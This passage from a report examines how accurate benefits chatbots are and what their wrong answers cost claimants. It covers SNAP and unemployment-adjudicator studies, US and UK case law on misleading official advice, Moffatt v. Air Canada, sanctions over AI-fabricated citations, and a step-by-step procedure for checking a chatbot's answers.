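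Other participants wanted to check the answers. One liked the idea of a chatbot because it would save her an hour on hold, but said she would look for the official website and call the SNAP office to confirm what it told her. If she does both every time, the chatbot may not save her any time. Someone who can't get through to the office has to choose between acting on an unchecked answer and doing nothing.

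People also trusted the assistant in some ways and not in others. One participant, who said a caseworker had recorded a false income for them, thought AI would be more neutral but still preferred to get information from caseworkers because of the caseworkers' experience. Others feared that AI would apply the rules more strictly and refuse more people, even though this assistant only gave information. An applicant with that fear might ignore a correct explanation of why she qualifies.

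The researchers recruited the ten participants through a Reddit forum about SNAP. The participants rated their digital skills highly, and nine had a bachelor's or professional degree. People who are less comfortable online might follow a chatbot's answers more readily or avoid chatbots altogether, and these interviews can't show which is more likely.

### Drafting questions for unemployment claims in Colorado

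Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, studied adjudicators who decide unemployment insurance claims in Colorado. When someone files a claim after leaving a job, the adjudicator often has to ask the claimant or the former employer for more information. The researchers built a tool from two small language models, one to suggest topics and the other to draft the questions.

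Eight adjudicators worked on real past claims, using the tool in some weeks and not in others, and produced 788 drafts. Six quality reviewers and senior managers then compared drafts for the same claim without knowing whether a person or the tool had written them.

All eight adjudicators called the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly. Half thought it saved them time. But the average drafting time fell by only four seconds, which could easily be chance, and the reviewers didn't clearly prefer the drafts written with the tool. Adjudicators who used it asked slightly more questions, an average of 4.3 instead of 3.8. As with the SNAP caseworkers, people's opinions of the tool didn't reliably reflect whether it helped them.

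Comparing the tool only with past practice would also have been misleading, because the tool could have received credit for an improvement that didn't depend on it. In 54 percent of comparisons, reviewers preferred the models' drafts to the questions originally sent, and in 31 percent they preferred the original questions. But they also preferred adjudicators' unaided drafts from the trial to the original questions, by 56 percent to 26. The adjudicators may have been unusually skilled, or more careful because they knew they were in a trial.

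Magesh and colleagues found no evidence of overreliance or underreliance. Adjudicators sent the models' draft unchanged 22 percent of the time and almost completely rewrote it only 1 percent of the time. Reviewers strongly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones, so the editing improved them. These results are encouraging, but the study is a weaker test than the SNAP experiment because the researchers didn't plant errors to see whether adjudicators would catch them, and a set of follow-up questions has no single right answer. An unchanged draft may have been good enough to send, or the adjudicator may have missed something.

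The adjudicators' work may also have made the tool easier to use well. They specialised in one programme and had the claim in front of them, whereas the SNAP caseworkers had to judge unfamiliar rules from memory. Editing a draft also requires closer reading than choosing from a list of answers does.

The clearest improvement came from two adjudicators who said the tool often helped them find topics they would have missed. Reviewers strongly preferred the drafts these two wrote with the tool, which eliminated the gap between their work and their colleagues' stronger work. Two people are far too few to support a firm conclusion, but the caseworker experiment also found that correct suggestions helped most where people did worst without them.

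## What a wrong answer costs a claimant and who is responsible

When a caseworker in the California experiment followed a wrong suggestion, no client lost anything. In a real case, the claimant usually bears the loss, and its size depends on the kind of mistake and how soon somebody notices it.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

| Wrong answer | Usual result | Record of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| "You are not eligible" | No claim, and often no back payment for the months before a later claim | Usually none outside the chat |
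| "You are eligible" or "You don't need to report that" | A refusal, or an overpayment to repay, sometimes with a penalty | The agency's letter |
| An appeal deadline that is too late | A lost appeal, or payments that stop during the appeal | The agency's letter |
| An invented fact or citation | Lost credibility, costs or dismissal | A decision or court order, often public |

Suppose a chatbot's wrong answer in April 2026 leads the packer in Ohio to believe until March 2028 that she can't get disability benefits. SSDI has a waiting period of five full months, so if she stopped work in mid-March 2026, her first payment would have been for September 2026. A claim made in March 2028 can be backdated only 12 months, to March 2027. She loses six months of SSDI, which at $1,500 a month is $9,000. SSI pays nothing for the months before a claim, so if she had qualified for that instead, she would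 have lost 23 months of payments. PIP doesn't pay for the time before a claim either.

Being wrongly told "you are eligible" mostly wastes a claimant's time, because the agency makes its own decision. Wrong advice about reporting earnings can leave the claimant in debt. For someone with no other income, SSA ignores the first $85 of monthly earnings, then reduces SSI by $1 for every $2 earned above that. A man who earns $485 a month should get $200 less. If a chatbot tells him such a small job doesn't matter, and SSA finds out about it after ten months of full payments, he owes $2,000. SSA can waive the debt if he wasn't at fault and repayment would be unfair or cause hardship, but he had a duty to report his earnings, and a chatbot's answer may not excuse him.

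Agencies sometimes excuse missed deadlines. SSA accepts late appeals for good cause, and under its regulations it considers whether it misled the claimant and whether illness or limited English made it harder to file on time. DWP can accept a late request for a mandatory reconsideration up to 13 months after its decision. A claimant misled by a commercial chatbot can't say that the agency misled her, so she would have to rely on her health or other circumstances.

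### Why discouraged claimants go uncounted

An agency can count the claims it refuses, but not the people who gave up before applying. The chatbot's developer may still have the conversation, but it doesn't know whether the person was eligible or later applied, and the person doesn't know that she lost anything.

*Deemed Filing Date Based on Misinformation*, a Social Security Administration (SSA) regulation on wrong advice from its staff, gives the example of Ms Hill, who has to stop work at 22 because of illness. An SSA employee tells her that she needs 20 quarters of insured work and has only 16. The general rule does require 20, but people who become disabled before 31 need fewer. She learns this by chance a year later, from an article. A chatbot that found the general rule but missed the exception would make the same mistake, and a claimant who never came across such an article would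 go on believing it.

False citations are much easier to count than wrong answers that stop people from claiming, because judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to look for false citations and courts publish the results. There is a public tracker of court matters involving AI hallucinations, but no equivalent for people who never claimed. This difference isn't evidence that invented cases do more damage than wrong answers about eligibility. To measure the effect of wrong eligibility answers, researchers would have to find people who asked a chatbot and didn't apply, then work out whether they would have qualified. Nobody appears to have done this.

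### Schweiker v. Hansen: wrongly told she was ineligible

People lost benefits because of wrong advice long before chatbots existed, and two US Supreme Court cases set out how far the government is responsible for such advice. Both concern estoppel, a rule that can stop someone from going back on a statement after another person has reasonably relied on it.

On 12 June 1974, a woman named Hansen spent about 15 minutes asking Don Connelly, an SSA field representative, whether she could get mother's insurance benefits, a payment available after the death of a spouse or former spouse. Connelly said no. She later testified that he told her she was ineligible because she had been divorced when her former husband died, but an amendment had made her eligible about a year and a half earlier. Connelly also didn't recommend that she file a written application, although SSA's Claims Manual told staff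 to do so for anyone unsure of their eligibility.

Hansen learned in May 1975 that she was eligible, and applied in writing. SSA paid her for the previous 12 months, the most the law then allowed. She argued that the 12 months should be counted back from the interview instead. Assuming she applied as soon as she learned of the mistake, it cost her about eleven months of benefits.

Two lower courts agreed with her. The appeals court reasoned that she had met every substantive condition for the benefit and had missed only a procedural one, because an official hadn't followed his own manual. In *Schweiker v. Hansen* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed without hearing full argument. Congress had said that only a person who "has filed application" could receive the benefit, and the majority held that courts must respect the conditions Congress sets for spending public money, whether substantive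 or procedural. The manual was a 13-volume internal handbook with no legal force. If breaking it could bind SSA, a mistake in any of countless conversations could override the requirement to apply in writing. Earlier cases had left open whether "affirmative misconduct" by an official might ever bind the government, but Connelly's errors fell well short of that.

The majority also thought he had caused no failure that Hansen "could not correct at any time". This seems the weakest part of the opinion, because she could correct the mistake only once she knew about it, and by then the limit on back payment ruled out benefits for the earlier months.

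Justice Marshall, joined by Justice Brennan, dissented on similar grounds. He pointed out that giving this advice was Connelly's job and that people with no knowledge of Social Security law are bound to give it great weight. In his view, the government may be barred from refusing a benefit to someone who otherwise qualifies if an official's misconduct directly caused her to miss a purely procedural requirement. He also complained that the majority had given lower courts no usable test, only the message that "we will know an estoppel when we see one".

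Congress changed the result in 1989. If wrong information from a Social Security Administration (SSA) employee stopped someone from applying, SSA must now treat her as having applied on the day she got the information or the day she met the other conditions, whichever was later. Someone in Hansen's position could therefore recover the lost months today, provided she can prove what happened with more than her own word. SSA prefers a letter or its own record of the call, but it will consider other evidence, such as a statement from a neighbour who came with her. SSA's *Misinformation* (2023), a section of its staff manual, tells staff to decide in the claimant's favour unless there is reasonable doubt or contradictory evidence.

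The 1989 law covers only people who didn't apply because of the wrong information. It doesn't help someone who missed an appeal deadline or earned too much.

### OPM v. Richmond: given an old earnings rule

Charles Richmond, a former welder for the US Navy in San Diego, earned too much to keep receiving his disability pension. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which runs benefits for federal employees, had approved his disability retirement in 1981 because of poor eyesight. The pension would stop if he could again earn close to his old pay. Until 1982, that meant earning at least 80 percent of the current pay for his old job two years in a row. Congress then changed the test to a single year.

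Richmond drove a school bus part time and earned an average of $12,494 a year from 1982 to 1985, which was under the limit. In 1986 he had the chance to work overtime, so he asked a Navy personnel specialist how much he could earn. The specialist told him the old two-year rule and gave him an OPM form that also described it. The form had been correct when OPM wrote it in 1981. Richmond took the overtime, earned $19,936 and lost six months of his pension, worth $3,993.

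A chatbot makes the same kind of error when it repeats an old figure from its training text. Richmond asked the right question in advance and got an official document, as advisers recommend. An appeals court thought the facts so unusual and extreme that OPM should pay.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990). Justice Kennedy's majority opinion rests on the Constitution's Appropriations Clause, which allows money to leave the Treasury only under a law passed by Congress. Congress had provided money for pensions that met the statutory conditions, and Richmond's pension didn't meet them for those six months. If officials' mistaken statements could oblige the Treasury to pay, officials who disliked a new restriction could defeat it by telling people that it didn't apply to them.

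The majority also noted that Congress had let people sue the government over many kinds of wrongdoing by its staff but had specifically excluded misrepresentation, and it saw Richmond's claim as one for misrepresentation under another name. It added that Congress could choose to help people in his position, as it had after *Hansen*. It also reasoned that if the government had to pay for every mistake, it would probably give people less information, which would most hurt those who can't afford private advice.

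Justice Stevens agreed with the result but called the constitutional argument "nothing but a red herring". Congress provides money for whole programmes, he wrote, so a pension payment doesn't become unconstitutional because somebody misread an eligibility rule. He doubted that the majority would apply such a harsh rule to a disabled serviceman who permanently lost his whole pension after relying on an official promise. He thought Richmond's case less extreme, partly because of the extra wages. Richmond earned about $7,400 more in 1986 than in an average earlier year, which is more than he lost.

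Justice Marshall dissented again, with Justice Brennan. He saw the question as "who should bear the burden of the Government's error". He argued that Congress expects officials to run a programme fairly, so courts can read an exception into a statute for someone whom those officials have misled. The Supreme Court had done something similar in 1951 for a man who lost his right to citizenship after wrong advice from the State Department. Marshall also noted that lower courts had been considering estoppel claims for almost thirty years without noticeably draining public money.

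The majority's practical worry was endless claims from people who misremembered or invented a conversation, while Marshall focused on one man who had the government's own form. A rule limited to written advice might have addressed much of that worry, though not the majority's constitutional argument. The majority left open whether estoppel could ever succeed against the government in a case that isn't about money.

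### Whether this reasoning would reach a government chatbot

No court appears to have ruled on a wrong benefits answer from a government chatbot, so the conclusions below are inferences from the two judgments and SSA's rules.

*Richmond* would probably defeat a claim for money that relied only on the chatbot's answer. The decision depends on whether a statute authorises the payment, whatever the source of the wrong advice. Advice from a personnel specialist and an official form wasn't enough in that case, so it's hard to see why a chatbot's answer would be. The majority's fear that the public would lose free information applies here too, since an agency that had to pay for each wrong answer might switch its chatbot off.

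The majority's practical argument that it is unrealistic to expect perfect performance from hundreds of thousands of employees applies less well to a chatbot. A chatbot is a single system that an agency can test before release and correct for everyone at once, so its errors may be less excusable. But it can also give thousands of people the same wrong answer, and a court worried about the Treasury might treat that as a reason to be stricter.

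As the rules stand, a claimant misled by a language model would probably lose under the 1989 law. A saved chat would prove exactly what she asked and what she was told, which is difficult after a phone call, but the law requires the wrong information to come from an SSA employee acting in an official capacity. SSA's manual also excludes general information on its website and information from other agencies. The claimant could reply that an answer about her own age and work record isn't general, and that SSA already lets State Department staff abroad stand in for its employees. But those staff are people, and the statute refers to an "officer or employee".

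She might have a stronger case if the wrong answer led to an overpayment. SSA's SSDI regulations treat people as not at fault if they accepted too much money because an official source within the agency gave them wrong information about the law. A chatbot on SSA's own website fits "official source" more easily than "employee", but a commercial chatbot fits neither.

### Recovery of overpaid Universal Credit in the UK

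Universal Credit is the main means-tested benefit for working-age people in the UK. Under section 71ZB of the Social Security Administration Act 1992, DWP can recover any Universal Credit overpayment, even if DWP made the mistake and the claimant reported everything correctly. Under an older rule, it can generally recover a PIP overpayment only if somebody misrepresented or failed to disclose a relevant fact. A claimant who gets both benefits may therefore have to repay a Universal Credit overpayment but not a PIP overpayment caused by a similar official error.

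DWP can choose not to recover the money, and British courts can review that choice. In *R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023), DWP had assured a claimant that her Universal Credit payments were right when they were too high. The High Court ruled that DWP's refusal to waive the debt was unlawful, partly because she had a "legitimate expectation", meaning that it would be unfair to let a public body break a clear promise she had relied on. This gives a misled claimant in England an argument that *Richmond* rules out in the United States, though she may need a lawyer and a court case to use it.

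Whether an answer from GOV.UK Chat could create such an expectation is again a matter of inference. English courts generally require a statement that is clear, unambiguous and free of relevant qualifications. A court might well decide that the caveat after the chatbot's "no" about the £33,000 pension and the notice that the tool doesn't give advice are both qualifications.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

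Air Canada, a private company, has had to pay for its chatbot's mistake. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt looked on the airline's website for a reduced bereavement fare from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot said that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. It linked to a page with the real policy, which ruled out requests made after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets, applied within a week and spent months trying to get a refund. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused to give the refund.

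The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. A person who claims this has to show that:

1. the other party owed them a duty of care;
2. it told them something untrue or misleading;
3. it was careless in doing so;
4. they reasonably relied on the information;
5. they suffered a loss as a result.

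Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which it called "a remarkable submission". It held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of the site against another. It ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

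That reasoning is attractive for benefits claimants, who also get one answer from a chatbot and a different one from a linked page, but they may not be able to rely on it. A small claims decision doesn't bind other courts, and Air Canada hurt its own case by relying on contract terms that it never produced. In the United States, the exclusion of misrepresentation claims described in *Richmond* would block a similar claim against a federal agency. Air Canada had also misdescribed its own policy to its own customer, whereas a general chatbot that misstates SSA's rules is describing another organization's policy. The chatbot developer's terms may also warn users not to rely on it.

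### What chatbot providers say about legal advice

OpenAI told a federal court in Chicago in May 2026 that users agree under its terms not to rely on ChatGPT's content as a substitute for professional advice, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Its October 2025 usage policies also barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal advice without a licensed professional's involvement. Such terms make it harder for a claimant to argue that she reasonably relied on an answer, though a court could still decide that they don't protect the company in every case.

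An insurer, Nippon Life, brought the Chicago lawsuit against OpenAI. Kalish (2026) describes the allegations in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*. Graciela Dela Torre settled a long-term disability insurance claim in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening it, and he said the release she had signed ruled that out. She allegedly uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and ChatGPT said he had. According to Nippon Life, she then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write more than 60 filings across two lawsuits, and the filings contained one fabricated citation.

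In *Nippon v. Open AI Complaint* (2026), the insurer Nippon Life accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, practising law without a licence and abuse of process. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT isn't a person and has no legal knowledge or intent. It says Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT, and that she was responsible for the arguments she made. Kalish thinks this defence conflicts with OpenAI's praise of ChatGPT as a tool that advances access to justice, but a tool can be useful without intending anything. A better reply for Nippon Life is that OpenAI designed the tool and should answer for it.

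The case was still pending on 9 October 2026. Even if Nippon Life wins, claimants may gain little, since the insurer wants compensation for its own losses. A ruling that OpenAI had practised law without a licence could also lead companies to make their chatbots refuse legal questions, leaving people who can't find an adviser without an answer.

### The 2025 sanctions in a disability insurance case

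For now, courts hold the person who signs a filing responsible for it. Judge James Graham of the federal court for southern Ohio says so explicitly in his October 2025 *Standing Order on the Use of Generative AI*. The order requires anyone who used generative AI, with or without a lawyer, to name the tool and certify that they have checked the sources and that everything is accurate.

Two months later, a federal judge in Columbus, Ohio, sanctioned a man representing himself in a dispute over long-term disability insurance, a private benefit separate from SSDI. Mealey's *Noting AI Fabrications, Other Issues, Judge Sanctions Pro Se Disability Claimant* (2025) reports that the judge dismissed his case, ordered him to pay $1,500, declared him a vexatious litigant and restricted his future filings.

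The judge dismissed the lawsuit mainly because the man's use of AI had produced fabricated citations and was apparently continuing, and because of "his repeated failure to appear". Failing to appear can lead to dismissal by itself, so the case doesn't show that fabricated citations alone would have done so. The dismissal was "without prejudice", which normally leaves a person free to sue again, but the filing restrictions and any deadline in his policy could make that difficult.

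Other penalties have been lighter. An employee suing an Oklahoma school district cited fictitious cases in an AI-assisted motion. The district asked for $7,000 to cover its time, but the judge fined him $500, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers' AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* (2026). Mr Gunnarsson, in the UK tax case, was not sanctioned, whereas Ms Mavy lost her lawyer and her brief over citations she hadn't written.

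### Documented losses of public benefits

There appears to be no documented case of someone losing a public benefit because they followed a chatbot's wrong answer. Dela Torre's case is the closest, but she had settled before she turned to ChatGPT, her benefit came from a private insurer, and most of the details are one side's allegations. The man in Columbus lost a lawsuit over private insurance, partly for other reasons. The errors in US veterans' claims came from an agency's own software rather than from claimants following bad advice.

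Some accounts that sound like evidence are hypothetical. Ortiz Law Firm, an American firm that handles disability claims, gives the made-up example of a claimant who relies on an AI tool, misses an appeal deadline and loses the right to benefits. The firm has an obvious interest in persuading people to hire a lawyer.

Such losses have very likely occurred, because chatbots still make mistakes about benefits and some people accept their answers without checking. But nobody knows how many people have lost money this way, how much they have lost, or how their number compares with the number who claimed a benefit only because a chatbot told them it existed. The second group is just as hard to count, because claim forms don't normally ask where the applicant heard about the benefit.

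## How to check an answer or a draft before using it

Claimants usually suffer the consequences of a wrong answer, so they or their advisers need to catch errors before acting on it. Checking an answer or draft means comparing each statement in it with an authoritative source independent of the model. That source is the statute, regulation or official guidance for a benefits rule, and the claimant or a record such as her decision letter for a fact about her life.

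The Administrative Review Tribunal (2026), which reviews Australian government decisions, uses a similar definition in a practice direction of 20 August. Anyone who uses generative AI in a case must check the output against the facts, evidence, legal authorities or other sources before relying on it. They also can't rely only on the tool to verify its own output.

### Why asking "are you sure?" is not a check

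If a claimant asks a chatbot "are you sure?", the model writes another answer from the same training and conversation, with no new evidence about the rule. It may defend a wrong figure, or apologise and change a correct one. The Administrative Review Tribunal warns that these tools may confirm that information is accurate when it isn't.

An immigration adviser cited Horleston, a Court of Appeal decision that does not exist. When three British judges looked into it, they put the same question to Google's AI in slightly different ways, and it named different panels of judges for the case, according to the Upper Tribunal's *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026). The names were plausible because those judges were sitting in the Court of Appeal at the time.

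If two answers to the same question conflict, at least one of them must be wrong. Matching answers can also be wrong, as in the test of Medicaid income limits, where models sometimes gave the same wrong figure twice. Asking another company's model is probably a better check than asking the same one again, but both may have learned from the same outdated pages. If the chatbot searches and links to an official page, the claimant can verify the answer by reading that page.

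### A five-step procedure

1. Split the answer into separate claims. "You can appeal online within 60 days" contains two, one about the method and one about the deadline.
2. Open the current official source for each claim. A search engine's AI summary of the source doesn't count.
3. Confirm that the source applies to the claimant's country or state, to the relevant date and to her circumstances.
4. Look for exceptions and deadlines that the answer left out. Read the whole section around the rule, and search the page for words such as "unless", "except" and "days".
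5. If the model has written a draft, have the claimant confirm every personal fact in it.

The fourth step is the hardest because the answer contains nothing to look up. Someone with little time or energy should first check any claim that would lead them to miss a deadline, decide not to apply, or fail to report a change, since those mistakes are the hardest to undo.

### The answer "You have 60 days to appeal"

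Suppose a man in Ohio has received SSDI for six years because of a back injury. SSA sends him a letter dated 2 November 2026 saying he is no longer disabled. He asks a chatbot how long he has to appeal, and it replies, "You have 60 days to appeal."

The sources support this claim. The Social Security Administration's (SSA's) *Your Right to Question the Decision Made on Your Claim* gives 60 days from receiving the letter as the general rule, and SSA assumes that a letter arrives within five days of its date. Counting from 7 November, the assumed date of receipt, he has until 6 January 2027. SSDI is a federal programme, so the deadline is the same in every state. The leaflet dates from March 2025, but SSA's *Notification of a Title II Overpayment* (2026), a section of the staff manual revised on 30 September, still allows 65 days from the date on the letter, which gives the same deadline.

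The missing deadline appears two pages later in the leaflet. If he appeals within 10 days of receiving the letter, his payments continue while SSA reconsiders. He therefore has until 17 November, seven weeks earlier than the date he would have worked out from the chatbot's answer. The same section of the manual counts 15 days from the date on the letter, which gives the same date.

The leaflet also doesn't mention that he must ask for continued payments, as well as appeal, within the 10 days. This requirement is in the regulation on SSDI, the Social Security Administration's *Continued benefits pending appeal of a medical cessation determination*. He makes the request in a signed statement, according to the Social Security Administration's *Statutory Benefit Continuation (SBC)* (2006), another section of the staff manual. SSA should ask him for the statement when he appeals, but it would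 be risky to wait until the ninth day and assume that the appeal form is enough.

The rules are nearly identical when SSA stops SSI on medical grounds, according to the Social Security Administration's *Continued disability or blindness benefits pending appeal of a medical cessation determination*. They are different if SSA stops or cuts SSI for another reason, such as too much income. The table gives the periods for three kinds of decision, counted from the day the claimant receives the letter. The two SSI rows come from SSA's *Understanding Supplemental Security Income Appeals Process* (2025).

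| SSA's decision | Time to appeal | Keeping payments during the appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses a first application | 60 days | Not available |
| Ends SSDI or SSI on medical grounds | 60 days | Appeal and ask for continued payments within 10 days |
| Cuts or stops SSI for a non-medical reason | 60 days | Appeal within 10 days for no gap. After that, payments may fall for a time, then restart |

The chatbot's answer would therefore have been complete for the packer, whose first application SSA refused, but it omits something vital for the man with the back injury. Either of them could ask "how long do I have to appeal?", so the chatbot has to ask what the letter decided or give both deadlines.

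He also needs to know that if he loses, SSA will ask him to repay the continued payments. He can ask SSA to waive the debt, and it will consider doing so if he appealed in good faith. SSA assumes that he did unless he failed to cooperate, for example by missing a medical examination without good reason. He can instead choose to keep only Medicare, the federal health insurance, which he would not have to repay.

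If he misses the 10 days, SSA will accept a late request only if he had good cause. If he loses the reconsideration, he has another 10 days to ask to keep his payments until a judge decides. If the judge rules against him, the payments end, even if he appeals further.

A safer answer would be "You have 60 days to appeal. To keep your payments during the appeal, you must appeal and ask for them in writing within 10 days of getting the letter. You may have to repay them if you lose."

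### Confirming the facts in a draft

The adviser can go through a draft one sentence at a time and ask the claimant where each fact came from. The adviser would then catch the symptom of numb fingers that the model added to one of the packer's drafts.

The adviser should ask questions that make the claimant describe her difficulties again in her own words, such as "What happens when you pick up a pan?", and compare her answers with the draft. If asked "Is this all right?" after four pages, a tired claimant may just say yes. The adviser should also ask her for dates, amounts and the number of bad days, because a model can change them while rewording. The claimant should see the final version too, since a model asked to shorten the draft may remove a qualification she has already approved.

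### Software that does part of the check

Some developers use ordinary software for part of the work because it can apply a fixed rule the same way every time. In *PeerCoPilot*, for example, GPT-4 extracts a client's details, and fixed formulas assess eligibility. GPT-4 then writes a reply that combines the result with suggested goals, local services and follow-up questions.

The developers wrote the formulas by hand from government websites because GPT-4 could give wrong or outdated rules. Someone has to notice when a limit changes, but the developers can then update it by correcting one line.

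The published results cover the suggested services in more detail than the formulas. The researchers compared PeerCoPilot with an ordinary GPT-4o mini chatbot in two scenarios. Staff had vetted 92 percent of the services PeerCoPilot suggested, compared with 48 percent of the chatbot's. None of PeerCoPilot's links were bad, compared with 11 percent of the chatbot's. But experts found its housing suggestions less useful than the chatbot's, because PeerCoPilot's database had fewer housing entries. The main evaluation doesn't report a separate accuracy figure for benefit eligibility.

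The formulas can't correct a wrong fact. Suppose a client has $1,800 in a current account and $600 in a savings account, and GPT-4 records "total savings: $600". The formula correctly puts $600 below the $2,000 limit for SSI, but the client has $2,400. A simple safeguard would be to ask the client to confirm the extracted facts before the formulas run. GPT-4 could also misreport a correct result when it writes the reply.

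### Testing a CalFresh notice against the law

In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) describe a system that checks the reason an agency gives for its decision. They tried it on CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. Counties must send a notice explaining the legal basis for each CalFresh decision.

1. The software splits the state's CalFresh manual into provisions. OpenAI's o1 model turns each one into a logical rule, which keeps its section number.
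2. Other software extracts the county's reason, its decision and the facts of the case from the published record of an appeal hearing.
3. The o1 model turns the county's reason into the same kind of logic.
4. A solver, which is a program that tests whether a set of statements can all be true together, compares the case with the rules. If they conflict, it lists a small set of rules involved in the conflict.

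In one case, San Diego County ended a man's benefits because his income was too high for a household of one. He had $728.11 a month in wages and $1,950.30 in unemployment benefits, a total of $2,678.41. The researchers used an income limit of $2,082 in their example, and the solver found no conflict. When they changed the decision to "eligible" but kept the same reason, the solver reported a conflict and identified the income rule.

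They did the same with 50 cases, ten on each of five subjects, for a total of 100 tests. The table shows the share the solver judged correctly. The last column shows how well the solver identified the rule behind the original decision, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

| Subject | Correct judgements | Score for finding the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | 100% | 0.83 |
| Residency | 100% | 0.79 |
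| Resources | 100% | 0.72 |
| Student status | 90% | 0.64 |
| Income | 100% | 0.51 |

The score in the last column falls when the solver misses the right rule or names extra ones. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla report that the solver consistently included the right rule. If so, an income score of 0.51 means only about a third of the rules it named were right. An adviser would still have to read them all, though that is much quicker than reading the whole manual.

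The test was also easier than real notices would be. Reversing the decision produces contradictions such as "your income is too high, so you qualify", which a county is unlikely to write. A county is more likely to get the income wrong, and the test doesn't cover that error. A conflict shows only that the county's stated reason doesn't support its decision, not that the claimant is eligible.

As with PeerCoPilot, the remaining weakness is wrongly extracted facts, and the researchers acknowledge that these errors can carry through to the result. Such errors could have occurred at several points in the San Diego case. The hearing record contains two income limits, $2,082 for households that qualify under a broader rule and $1,354 for others. The county used $1,354. This man's income was above both, but for someone with $1,800 a month, the result would depend on which limit the software used.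 His unemployment benefit was $900 every two weeks, which the county multiplied by 2.167 to get a monthly figure. A model that doubled it instead would get a figure $150 too low.

Hearing records also set out the facts in an orderly way. A claimant with a new notice would have to supply payslips, bank statements and her own account, and extracting facts from these is probably harder. The model also writes the rules, so it could drop an exception, as GPT-4o did when it turned Georgia's SNAP rules into a program. Somebody who knows the law needs to check the encoded rules before anyone relies on them.

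### What English courts and tribunals require of lawyers

The High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) arose partly from a man's claim for temporary housing while the council reviewed its decision on his homelessness application. His barrister's written argument cited a decision called El Gendi, which does not exist. The reference number belonged to a case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to provide housing during such a review. Reading the section would have revealed the mistake, because it says that a council "may" do so.

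The court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check it against authoritative sources before they advise a client or go to court. These sources include the government's legislation database and the National Archives' collection of judgments, which are both free to search. The duty also applies to lawyers who rely on research someone else did with AI. Heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to ensure their colleagues comply.

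The court listed penalties ranging from public criticism and costs orders to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It thought criticism alone would rarely be enough, and said that free chatbots could not do reliable legal research. Chatbots have improved a great deal since June 2025, but a lawyer's duty to check their output doesn't depend on how often it is wrong.

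The Upper Tribunal later referred a solicitor to his regulator after he filed grounds that a junior colleague had drafted and he had not checked. The grounds contained several false citations. The tribunal held that a supervisor who misses false citations in a junior's work is likely to be more to blame than a lawyer who fails to check his own. It also held that the guidance in *Ayinde* applies to regulated immigration advisers who aren't solicitors.

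Lawyers who bring a judicial review claim in that tribunal must now sign a statement confirming that each authority they cite exists, that the citation leads to it and that it supports the point. Because the statement covers every authority, spot checks like those that failed in *Mavy* are not enough. A lawyer could still sign it after citing a decision that a later court has overruled, because it doesn't cover whether the authority is still good law.

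An advice charity could reasonably adopt the same rules, although neither judgment concerns benefits advisers, many of whom aren't lawyers. The charity could name one person to check each letter before sending it, and have that person open every source. It should heed the tribunal's warning that uploading a client's confidential documents to an open tool such as ChatGPT breaches confidentiality. An adviser can usually check a rule without uploading the client's letter.

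### Rules for people without a lawyer

British rules for unrepresented people are much less specific. These people are responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, as the tribunal told Mr Gunnarsson, but there appears to be no set procedure for checking a PIP appeal. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report, proposes rules for civil cases in England and Wales but does not cover people who represent themselves, according to the Law Gazette.

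The Australian rules are the most useful model among those published so far, because they apply to everyone in a case, including people without a representative. Under the Administrative Review Tribunal's practice direction, whoever is responsible for a document written with AI must check, where relevant, that:

- the legal authorities exist and support the point;
- the evidence exists, and the document refers to it accurately;
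- the chronology is right;
- any outside research comes from a source that someone can find and read.

The rules forbid using AI to make up, exaggerate, change or add to anyone's evidence. The tribunal may ask people which tool they used, how they used it and who checked the result. If they break the rules, it can give the document less weight or tell them to correct it. The rules don't cover AI summaries that search engines produce automatically, unless the person materially relies on them.

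The tribunal has also issued an optional checklist for its users, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Administrative Review Tribunal adopts practice direction on generative AI use in proceedings*. The practice direction has its own list, which is not exhaustive and covers only what a document contains. A claimant could satisfy every item on it and still miss a 10-day deadline, so she would also need the fourth step of the procedure.

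### Who should do the checking

The people who most need a chatbot's help are often the least able to check its answers. The April 2025 guidance for English judges, which the Upper Tribunal quoted in *Gunnarsson*, notes that a chatbot may be the only help some people get and that they "rarely have the skills independently to verify legal information". A claimant with brain fog may have asked the chatbot because she couldn't work through the official pages. Even experienced caseworkers in the California experiment could not tell how accurate their chatbot was.

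In a recent tax case, a former restaurant owner without a lawyer sent a tribunal AI-written documents with invented citations. The tribunal found that nobody had reviewed or verified them. City AM's *Tax judge criticises ‘fabricated AI cases’ cited in appeal against HMRC* reports that the judge was sympathetic but dismissed the appeal. People who are told that they are responsible for checking may still be unable to do it.

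Advisers, agencies and developers should arguably do most of the checking. They know more, and a developer who corrects one answer protects everyone who later asks the same question. Agencies can also make checking easier. SSA could put the 10-day deadline beside the 60-day one in its leaflet instead of two pages later. Its regulations require staff to explain continued payments when someone appeals, but a person who appeals on day 30 hears this too late to meet the 10-day deadline. The original letter should also mention the right to continued payments, with wording and a layout that make it easy to notice and understand.

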